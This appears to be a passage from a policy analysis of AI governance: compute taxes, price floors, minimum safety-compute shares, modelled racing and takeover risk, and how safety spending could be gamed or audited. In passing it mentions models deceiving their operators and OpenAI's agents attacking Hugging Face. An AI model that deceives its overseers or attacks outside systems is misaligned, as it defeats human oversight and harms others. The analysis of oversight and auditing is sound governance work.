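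Both policies prevent some useful computing. In the table, the 200 million chip-hours that developers stop buying were worth between $2 and $3 each to them but cost $2. If those values are spread evenly over that range, developers lose about $100 million in benefits that nobody else receives, which economists call a deadweight loss. This loss is Brian Albrecht's main objection to compute taxes. Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) accepts that it is significant but defends a tax as an emergency source of government revenue. To be worthwhile, a safety levy or a price floor would have to prevent more harm than the benefits lost.

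The floor may still be better targeted than a simple levy. Scotland's minimum price mostly affected heavy drinkers because they bought the cheapest alcohol. Large AI developers sign long contracts, which Anthropic reports typically cost less per unit than short-term capacity, so a floor might raise their prices without affecting a university that rents a few chips for a week. But a government could achieve much the same with a levy that applied only to large buyers. Similarly, Griffith and colleagues find that alcohol taxes that vary by type of drink match the minimum price's effect on heavy drinkers and raise revenue. They also find that a minimum price combined with a levy on the windfall performs about as well overall. Shepherd and Dowling (2025), in *The price is right*, have since examined ways of taxing that windfall.

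### A minimum price for AI services

The argument for a service price floor is that a developer with thin profit margins may cut safety research first, because it brings in little revenue. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes price fixing among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between AI developers raises. Apart from antitrust, the economic argument for a floor also has problems.

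Prices have been falling without an obvious fall in margins. In September 2026, Anthropic said that a task cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. The company attributed this to lower prices and greater efficiency, and said it made the change "while preserving our margins". When a developer's costs fall as fast as its prices, a price cut does not take money from research.

Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough test of whether wider margins lead to more safety spending. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and the last row is an estimate.

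| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue left after that cost | $0.14 billion (12%) | $13.91 billion (85%) |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

In early 2025 Anthropic had almost nothing left after serving its customers, but money from investors let it spend at least eight times that amount on training, research and internal use. A young AI company's research budget depends on what investors expect it to earn later, so a thin margin today does not force it to cut safety research.

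A year later Anthropic had about $13.8 billion more left over, and its spending on compute for training, research and internal use had risen by about $4.7 billion. If safety received 6% of that compute in both years, as it did of research compute in one week of July 2026, spending on safety compute rose by about $280 million, a substantial increase but only 2% of the additional margin. There is no safety figure for 2025, and the estimate leaves out researchers' salaries. Still, there is no sign that Anthropic used its wider margin mainly for safety. It spent enough elsewhere to make an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year.

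A minimum price might speed up the race. If developers can't compete on price, they have to compete on quality, which in this industry largely means capability. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals', a problem a minimum price would not have helped with. A developer whose main advantage is a low price would suffer most.

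In Jensen's model, a service price floor would make the prize larger by widening margins. Doubling the prize affects a firm's choices in the same way as halving both the price of compute and the cost of a disaster. If theta is high enough for a compute price floor to improve safety, a service price floor would therefore reduce safety. If theta is low, the two effects oppose each other, because cheaper compute improves safety but a lower disaster cost relative to the prize gives firms less reason to avoid a disaster.

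A minimum price could also strengthen one of the main reasons labs race if it made the commercial prize more valuable. In Gan's illustrative model, racing labs create a higher risk of catastrophe than labs under a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap, and if the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. When Gan averages over the order in which he removes the causes of racing, the contest still accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. A price floor could weaken the contest only if it also made losing less painful, for example by keeping the second-placed firm profitable. But customers who have to pay the same price for either product will usually choose the better one.

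Higher prices would also change how developers use their chips. Gan cites estimates that a 1% rise in the price of AI output reduces sales volume by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If the figure is 1.1%, a 25% price rise would cut sales volume by about 22% and revenue by about 2%. A firm would gain mainly by needing fewer chips to serve its customers, and it could use the spare chips to train a stronger model. Firms with customers waiting for capacity might sell them the spare capacity instead. The developers could agree to reserve part of the spare compute or the extra margin for safety, but they could do that without fixing a price.

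## A minimum share of compute for safety

Developers could agree to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research instead of agreeing on a minimum price. This reserves compute for safety research directly, which a minimum price doesn't. But a firm that has to do more safety research can still choose what to cut to make room for it, and the effect on risk depends heavily on that choice.

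### The proposal for two minimums

The AI Futures Project's proposal of August 2026 combines the two minimums mentioned earlier, 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Developers would have to publish the safety research. This would give them little reason to use that compute for capability research, because their competitors would share the benefits. The government would measure how capable the developers' models are, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

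The group would first run a pilot with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%, partly to work out the publication rules. It is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI reaches a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be good today, but all support starting a moderate pilot now.

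The proposal assumes that the US government enforces the minimums. A footnote adds that agreement between companies, or enforcement by a state government, might be enough for some measures, without specifying which. A small safety minimum seems the most likely candidate, because a firm that kept to it would lose little if a rival cheated, whereas keeping to the 70% customer minimum while a rival ignored it could leave a firm far behind.

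A developer could get around the customer minimum by having an outside company use its models to produce training data and then buying that data. Compute counted as serving customers would then support capability research. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Gan's models start from the same split.

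| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 25% safety minimum, taken from customers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% safety minimum, taken from research | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 25% safety and 70% customer minimums | 5 | 25 | 70 |

With only a safety minimum, the developer can take all 20 extra units from customers and continue its capability research at full speed. With both minimums, it has to move at least 45 units out of capability research, 20 to safety and 25 to customers. The AI Futures Project notes that the customer minimum would slow progress even without a safety minimum. It combines the two to balance safety and feasibility.

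If the pace of research varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 5 units would at first give about 32% of the previous pace. His formulas then imply a takeoff period of about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would. In that case the takeoff period would last about 28 months.

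The slowdown would weaken over time. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of a developer's compute after 20 months is as much as 50% was at the start. By the end of the takeoff period, the restricted developer would be advancing at about 76% of the pace of an unrestricted one at the same level of capability. The AI Futures Project thinks the slowdown should instead strengthen over time. It expects the greatest danger late in the takeoff period, when extra time would also be more useful because more capable AI could help with safety research.

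The customer minimum lets developers keep earning money, but perhaps not much more than before. Moving from 45 to 70 units means selling 56% more. If each 1% price cut raised sales volume by 1.1%, the price would have to fall by about a third, and revenue would rise by only 4%. A developer would do better if it had a long queue of customers or if its customers found new uses for cheaper AI.

### A share or a fixed amount

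An agreement could set the safety minimum as a fixed amount of compute rather than a share, but that amount would soon become a small fraction of a growing developer's compute. If a developer starts with 100 units, a minimum of 5 units falls from 5% of its compute to 2.5% after one doubling and about 0.6% after three. A 5% share would by then require 40 units. The AI Futures Project lists both options but uses shares in its own proposal.

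While compute is growing, a constant share for safety leads to a lower chance of catastrophe than a fixed amount in both of Gan's scenarios, but how much lower depends on what drives safety research. In his main scenario, the speed of learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, so learning slows if the amount stays fixed as total compute grows. A constant 5% share leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe in that scenario. In the other, the speed depends on the amount, and a constant 5% share leads to a 59% chance. A fixed 5 units would leave it at 75%, because learning would never speed up.

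Fixed amounts have practical advantages, however. An inspector can check that a firm used 5 units for safety without knowing its total compute, which the firm may want to keep secret. Nor can the firm reduce its obligation by moving chips to a subsidiary that the agreement doesn't cover. A required share can also grow faster than a firm can use it well. If total compute rises from 100 to 800 units in 18 months, a 25% share is 200 units, 40 times the original 5. No firm could hire and train safety researchers that quickly, so AI systems would have to do much of the work.

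One compromise is to require the larger of a percentage and a fixed amount, such as 5% or 5 units. A growing firm would have to meet the percentage, and a firm that shrank to 80 units would still have to devote 5 units to safety. Another is a fixed amount that rises on a schedule. If it doubled every six months, 5 units would become 40 after 18 months. That would still be 5% for a firm whose compute grew at the same rate, but about 14% for one whose compute doubled only once a year, so slower-growing firms would probably object.

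### How racing firms respond

Gan's racing model shows why a safety minimum might achieve less than its size suggests. Three firms each divide their compute between capability research and serving customers, with a fixed share reserved for safety. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out what all three stood to gain. Otherwise, one firm wins a commercial prize, and a firm that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. In the baseline, a firm a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

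Arriving a month earlier raises the value of a firm's prospects by 2.75%. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting the money sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The firm weighs this gain against the extra danger but counts only its own third of the industry's potential loss. It therefore keeps speeding up until each month saved adds three times 2.75%, or about 0.083, to the danger, which Gan measures by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period.

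A common rule that delays all three firms equally doesn't change any firm's odds of winning. Waiting a month then costs them only 0.25%, because they get the money later, and together they take the whole danger into account. They would accept another month's delay if it reduced the danger by at least 0.25%, while a racing firm would need a reduction 33 times as large.

Gan assumes that racing firms put 50% of their compute into capability research, then sets the reward for arriving early at the level that makes this their best choice, so these figures do not measure how strongly firms want to race. If the odds of winning were half as sensitive to arriving early, the firms would put only 8% into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

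In the baseline, raising every firm's safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The firms offset part of this gain by raising capability research to 75%, the most the rule allows, because extra safety research makes speed less dangerous. If a common rule also sets the research share that is best for the group, the chance falls to 4.1%.

Other divisions of compute help explain the gap between 53.6% and 4.1%. The first two probabilities below are Gan's results, and the other three are calculated from his formulas.

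| Capability / safety / customers | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45, firms race with no rule | 18 months | 75% |
| 75 / 25 / 0, firms race with a safety minimum | 16 months | 53.6% |
| 50 / 25 / 25, customers give up the compute | 18 months | 46% |
| 30 / 25 / 45, research gives up the compute | 21 months | 36% |
| 5 / 25 / 70, both minimums apply | 33 months | 12% |

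If the firms kept capability research at 50%, the safety minimum would cut the chance of catastrophe by 29 percentage points, to 46%. But they race faster, which cancels about 8 of those points. Most of the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% therefore arises because a safety minimum doesn't slow capability research. The two minimums together reduce the chance to 12%, or to about 19% if the safety research advances capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes.

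The lowest chances of catastrophe require something close to a pause. With 5% of compute going to safety, the best common rule in Gan's model leaves 0.06% for capability research and stretches the takeoff period to 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the chance is still 47%. Such a limit might apply if a foreign rival were about a year behind. By the same formulas, the two minimums would cause a 15-month delay, or about 10 months if safety research also advanced capabilities.

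### What the model leaves out

When firms race under a 25% safety minimum in this model, they stop serving customers and put the remaining 75% of their compute into capability research. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the firms' objectives, so they have no reason to keep serving customers. Real developers would lose a great deal of revenue, and a firm that counted this loss would probably put well under 75% into capability research. The model may therefore overstate the extent to which faster racing offsets a safety minimum.

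But revenue might also encourage firms to race. If customers quickly switch to the best model, the firm that builds it first earns more from them during the race and improves its chance of winning the final prize. Gan acknowledges that adding service revenue to the model could change how fast firms race, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Because the model leaves out revenue, it also can't explain why safety spending is low. As Gan points out, a firm in the model that could choose its safety share would move compute from its customers to safety, since this would reduce the danger at no cost. He therefore fixes the share at 5%. The model can show what happens after an agreement raises the safety share, but the claim that competition keeps the share too low needs other evidence.

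The results also depend on how dangerous AI is at full speed. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan repeats his analysis with 25%. Racing firms then accept another month's delay if it reduces the danger by 1.7%, still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The best common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan doesn't report what a higher safety minimum would do in this case, but his formulas suggest that a 25% minimum would reduce the chance to about 12% if firms kept capability research at 50%, and to about 15% if they raised it to 75%.

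Many researchers think the danger is lower still, with median estimates of 5 to 10% in surveys that Gan cites. His explanation for racing fails below about 12%, because firms would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for arriving first. They would do so to get the benefits sooner, ignoring the risk to one another. The model therefore can't show how much a safety minimum would help if these researchers are right.

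### One cautious firm and the number of rivals

A firm that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of Gan's three firms cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. With a limit of 10%, the chance falls to 68% if one firm adopts it and to 52% if all three do.

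These results concern limits on capability research. A firm that acted alone and raised its safety share by using compute that had served customers would slow the race even less, because its own capability research would continue at full speed.

The number of firms also matters in Gan's model. Two racing firms put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three firms put in 50% and face 75%, while four put in 95% and face 81%. These figures assume that adding a firm doesn't raise the total danger if every firm's research share stays the same. If each new firm adds its own danger, firms may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises with each firm he adds, up to five.

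*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. In Gan's model, each firm brings its own compute, so adding a firm also increases the industry's total.

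Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, which gives them a strong reason to want an agreement. The paper includes commitment devices among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

A safety minimum would probably look more effective in their model than in Gan's. In their model, resources can go only to speed or safety, so every extra unit for safety has to come from speed. Gan's firms can instead take it from the resources that serve customers. Real developers can do the same, but unlike Gan's firms they lose revenue when they do, so the effect of a real safety minimum may lie between the effects in the two models.

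### Who should give up the compute

In a companion paper, Gan examines whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan models a regulator that divides one developer's compute to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers can lose only a set amount of service, about two months' worth in the main case, and no level of capability can be delayed by more than 12 months.

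Taking compute from customers reduces the service they get during the takeoff period. Taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends. The delay in getting that compute hurts them only if they can use it. In the main case, the safety compute should come from customers alone if they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, and partly from capability research if they would receive less.

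Suppose customers receive 45% of compute during the takeoff period. If they can then use all the compute that capability research releases, their share rises to 95%, so the compute for the extra safety research should come from their share. If the released chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45%, and capability research should give up some compute as well.

When compute goes to safety matters as much as where it comes from. A constant safety share of about 15%, taken from compute that would otherwise serve customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the same loss of service early in the takeoff period lowers it to 51%. The best such rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and drops back to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Starting early helps because safety knowledge gained then protects against all the later danger.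 Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

The AI Futures Project's plan moves in the opposite direction, raising the safety minimum from about 5% to 25%. The two are compatible if the pilot finishes before the takeoff period begins. If the increase comes during the takeoff period, the plan gives up some of the benefit of early research. Waiting could still make sense, because better AI may make safety research more productive. In Gan's model, this can justify shifting safety research later only if its productivity more than triples over the takeoff period.

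The 63.5% dividing line also depends on how compute is split at the start. If capability research initially uses more than about 64% of compute, giving some of it to safety delays the research so little that it should do so no matter how much customers can use later. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, since at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. But not all of that 73% was research, so research's share may have been below 64%.

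The reason to cut capability research also grows stronger as customers lose more service, because each further unit they lose is worth more to them. In the main case, once customers have given up about 30% of their service over the takeoff period, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking more from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that the research later releases.

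A safety minimum alone lets each firm decide where its safety compute comes from, and the firm will choose the source that hurts its business least rather than the one that makes catastrophe least likely. Adding a minimum share for customers removes most of that choice. Under the AI Futures Project's full proposal, a developer that started with 45% of its compute serving customers could not move any of that compute to safety.

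### Spending compared with risk

The most basic objection to a safety minimum is that spending on safety does not guarantee it. A firm could fill its quota with experiments that teach it little, or discover that its model deceives its operators and release it anyway. Even sincere research may not work well. Gan tests a rule that raises the safety share from 5% to 14.5% at customers' expense, varying how productive safety research is.

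| Productivity of safety research | 5% safety share | 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

In the table, the same increase in spending reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point if safety research is unproductive and by about 20 if it is productive. An inspector who saw only how compute was divided could not tell the two cases apart.

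The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the government would set a maximum. Companies would then have a reason to adopt safety measures that wouldn't count toward a spending minimum, such as a safer training method that needed ten times as much compute.

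The group's worked example assumes three companies and sets the ceiling on risk at roughly 1% per company per month, as part of a plan to reduce the total chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If all three stayed exactly at the ceiling for 18 months, the total would be about 42%. If the ceiling slowed them down and they took 30 months, the total would reach 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. An agreement therefore needs to limit the total risk as well as the monthly rate.

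Even the proposed 1% limit is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with aviation, where US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about one in 73,000 per hour. The group still thinks firms might find the limit extremely hard to meet, because AI could change so quickly during the takeoff period.

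A risk ceiling also depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. The proposal would use a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. If one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another at 3%, equal weights give an average of 1.6%, and the company fails. Giving the first assessor three quarters of the weight lowers the average to 0.9%, and the company passes. Companies would have a strong reason to press for lenient assessors, and a hostile government could choose harsh ones to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project recognises both dangers and considers compute minimums harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every company and leave less to judgement.

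Another option is to make the limits conditional. The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers first identify which kinds of automated AI research could be severely dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety research. This would avoid slowing progress when the danger was low, which matters to IFP because faster progress could also bring new medicines and economic growth. But a threshold is useful only if someone detects that a company has crossed it, and a company that starts moving compute only then may take months to build a useful safety programme.

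Under a safety minimum, firms would build that programme in advance. The minimum would also support research that firms might neglect under a risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project warns that a ceiling would reward firms for keeping near-term risk low without giving them enough reason to study the long-term problem of aligning much more capable systems. For example, a firm could meet next month's limit by restricting what its current model is allowed to do, without learning how to control the next one.

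## Deciding what counts as safety spending and checking it

A safety minimum is a fraction, so a firm can meet it either by doing more safety research or by changing what goes into the fraction. An agreement therefore has to settle which work counts as safety (the numerator), which compute makes up the total (the denominator), how long a period inspectors measure, and which partners and suppliers count as part of the firm.

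### Meeting a minimum on paper

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a quarter, 30 of them for safety research, and the agreement requires 5%. The developer is 20 units short, but it could report 5% in several ways without doing any more safety research.

| What the developer does | Safety it reports | Total it reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 30 units | 1,000 units | 3% |
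| Relabels 20 units of product training as safety | 50 units | 1,000 units | 5% |
| Moves 400 units of other work to a joint venture | 30 units | 600 units | 5% |
| Charges its safety team $3.41 per unit and other teams $2 | $102 | $2,042 | 5% |
| Bunches safety research in the one week that inspectors examine | 3.85 units | 77 units | 5% |

The joint venture removes 400 units from the developer's total, although the developer still benefits from the work. Renting those units has the same effect if the rule counts only chips that a developer owns. A rule could close both gaps by assigning compute to whoever uses it and dividing shared projects in proportion to what each partner contributes. Shared safety projects need to be divided the same way, because if two developers each fund half of a 10-unit project and both report 10 units, the industry appears to have spent 20 on safety.

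Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture would be hard to classify. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work as an outside evaluator, and the two also run a joint business group. An inspector would have to avoid counting a dollar once when Anthropic pays it and again when Accenture spends it, and would also have to subtract any of that money Accenture used to buy Anthropic's services.

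The $3.41 charge is a transfer price, the price one part of a company charges another. Counting chip-hours instead of dollars makes transfer prices irrelevant, but a firm could then give its safety team the oldest chips, so the count would need to weight each chip by how much computation it can do.

Unannounced inspections or complete logs would make it harder to cheat by bunching. But some bunching is legitimate, because a safety team may need a lot of compute just after a new model finishes training and little a month later. An annual average would allow for this, but it would also let a growing firm delay its safety research. If a firm's compute doubles halfway through the year, it could do no safety research for six months, devote 7.5% of its compute to it for the next six, and still average 5% for the year.

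### Five hard cases

Relabelling is harder to prevent because it depends on the definition of safety. One definition would count any work a firm does to reduce harm. A stricter one would count only work the firm would not do for commercial reasons. A third would count any work the firm publishes in full, regardless of motive.

| Type of work | Aims to reduce harm | Would not happen for commercial reasons | Firm publishes it in full |
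|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Counts | Mostly does not count | Rarely counts, since it would reveal training methods |
| Monitors over deployed systems | Counts | Counts beyond what the business needs | Rarely counts, since it would help attackers |
| Cybersecurity | Counts | Counts beyond what the business needs | Rarely counts, since it would help attackers |
| Interpretability that also speeds training | Counts | Counts in part | Counts, and rivals share the speed-up |
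| Grants to outside researchers | Counts | Mostly counts | Counts if the recipients publish |

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do things nobody asked for, but it is also much of what customers pay for. If it counted, a developer could meet a large minimum with ordinary product training. Excluding it would do little harm, because customers already give developers a reason to do it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, because it uses similar methods but may reduce the developer's sales.

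Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that check a deployed system for misuse or misbehaviour. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 4% of compute goes to misuse monitoring, so if monitoring counted, a firm with that split would need only one more percentage point to meet a 5% minimum. The AI Futures Project lists better monitoring as a possible use of safety compute. Counting monitoring would reward firms for watching their systems closely, which may protect people sooner than research does. But the cost of monitoring rises with customer traffic, so a firm could meet much of its obligation by selling more.

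Cybersecurity is similarly hard to classify because it protects both the public and the firm. A thief who stole a model could remove its safeguards, but the model is also the firm's most valuable property. The AI Futures Project thinks American developers are far from able to withstand government hackers. A rule could count only the additional security needed to withstand them, beyond what any careful company would buy. However, much of the cost is in staff and equipment, so a minimum set in chip-hours would count little of it.

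Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, a company that specialises in this research, to analyse its models during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", with OpenAI's own researchers as the primary audience. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Debugging might serve safety by exposing a model that deceives its operators, or capabilities by fixing a training run that was learning too slowly. Giving mixed projects half credit would be easy to administer, but a firm could then add 5 units of safety work to 95 units of capability research and claim credit for 50.

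Grants to outside researchers raise fewer doubts about purpose, but their value is easy to inflate. If an hour of computing costs a developer $1 to provide and sells for $3, a grant of a million hours could appear as $3 million. If the recipients used only 400,000 hours, the grant would have cost the developer $400,000. A rule should count only the hours that recipients use. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses access and tokens (the units in which developers sell model use) provided by AI companies. Counting such support toward the minimum would encourage firms to give more of it, but might also make evaluators reluctant to offend them.

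None of the three definitions handles all five cases well. Two separate minimums would probably work better, one for research and one for safeguards such as monitors and security, so that safeguard spending could not crowd out research as customer traffic grows. Ordinary instruction training would count towards neither.

### Checking by publication

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two and firms know much more about their projects than regulators do. It therefore wants firms to publish the work they do on the reserved compute, including all code and results by default, so that rivals would share any capability gains.

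Even if a firm must publish its results, it may still have reason to use the reserved compute for capability research. It has to use the compute for something, so capability research costs it no more than safety research would. Suppose a better training method would save each of four developers $10 million. The firm that discovers and publishes it gains no lead over the other three but still saves $10 million, while a safety result might save it nothing. The published method would also speed up research at every developer, including those outside the agreement. A low starting minimum limits this danger. A publication deadline would help too, because a firm that could wait a year to publish would keep its lead for that year.

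Publication can also make safety research less useful. A developer may refuse to use its latest production code and algorithms in an experiment if it has to release them afterwards. Its researchers might then study an older model and miss a problem that appears only in the newest one. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, or internal design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that they still published any capability progress.

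The exceptions might be large, judging by Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. That assessment concerned capability research, so safety projects should need fewer redactions. But if a project involved secret training methods, outsiders would again depend on the auditors' judgement.

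### Checking by audit

Under the alternative that the AI Futures Project considers competitive, firms can keep the research secret. Auditors would confirm that the reserved compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the firm would gain by using any capability insights in its own frontier models. The minimum would change with those gains. For example, if auditors judged that a fifth of the work behind a 25% minimum served capabilities, they could raise the minimum to 31.25%, which would leave 25% for safety.

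An audit lets researchers use the newest models and methods, so the work is more likely to apply to the systems that matter. Its weakness is that an examiner has to estimate an experiment's value to a firm that has every reason to understate it, and that value may depend on other projects the examiner has never seen. Two competent examiners could easily estimate 10% and 30%, which in the example would produce minimums of about 28% and 36%.

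Combining publication with audits might be better than either alone. Firms could publish work that reveals little about their frontier models and submit the rest to an audit. The agreement could limit how much unpublished work counts toward the minimum, so that firms don't keep everything secret.

### What the records can prove

Inspectors can check the total much more easily than the share that goes to safety. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute suits regulation partly because outsiders can detect and measure it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and a few companies dominate the supply chain for those chips. The paper describes possible tools, including reports of training compute from cloud providers and developers, an international chip registry,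 and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's records | How much compute a customer rented and when | Chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere, and the purpose of the work |
| Chip registry | Who holds how many chips | How much each chip runs, and for what |
| Monitoring of chips or networks | How busy the chips are, and perhaps whether they are training models or serving customers | Whether training is for safety or capabilities |
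| Developer's own job logs | Which team ran each job and under what label | Whether the label is true |
| Code review and staff interviews | What a job was meant to achieve | Jobs that nobody mentions or samples |

Inspectors can learn more by comparing these sources. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips for a developer, enough to supply 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the developer's job logs account for only 200 million, the missing 7.4% is larger than a 5% safety minimum. The chips may have been idle or under repair during those hours, or they may have run work that the developer left out of its total. Monitoring the chips could help inspectors tell which happened.

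Technical monitoring can't settle what counts as safety research. An experiment that trains a model to stop deceiving people and one that trains it to write better software can use the same chips in much the same way. The AI Futures Project suggests checking compute allocations directly with network taps, which observe traffic between machines, and using cryptographic proofs to verify that particular software ran. But even a perfect proof that a firm ran a certain program wouldn't show why the firm ran it.

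Employees often know how their firm divides its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify this division if penalties were harsh enough, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company. It also proposes using AI to assist auditors, since an operator can erase an AI's memory after it has seen confidential records. Current experience with AI assistance calls for some caution. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

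### What embedded auditors have seen

An embedded auditor has ongoing access to a company's systems and records, much as an employee does. Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision, in which federal supervisors work inside large banks and have broad access to the banks' data and staff, as Holland & Knight explain. Those supervisors work for the government, whereas AI developers have so far chosen their own assessors and negotiated the terms.

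METR has had the most relevant outside access and has already examined some of the records that a spending audit would need. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, for a later assessment of Anthropic, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data were good enough for METR to conclude with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

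That assessment was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, which began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

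OpenAI announced its own programme with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ considerably. Apollo Research and Transluce both study whether AI models misbehave.

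| Assessor | Access as of December 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First alignment assessment covers only that run |
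| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI has to join substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

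Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

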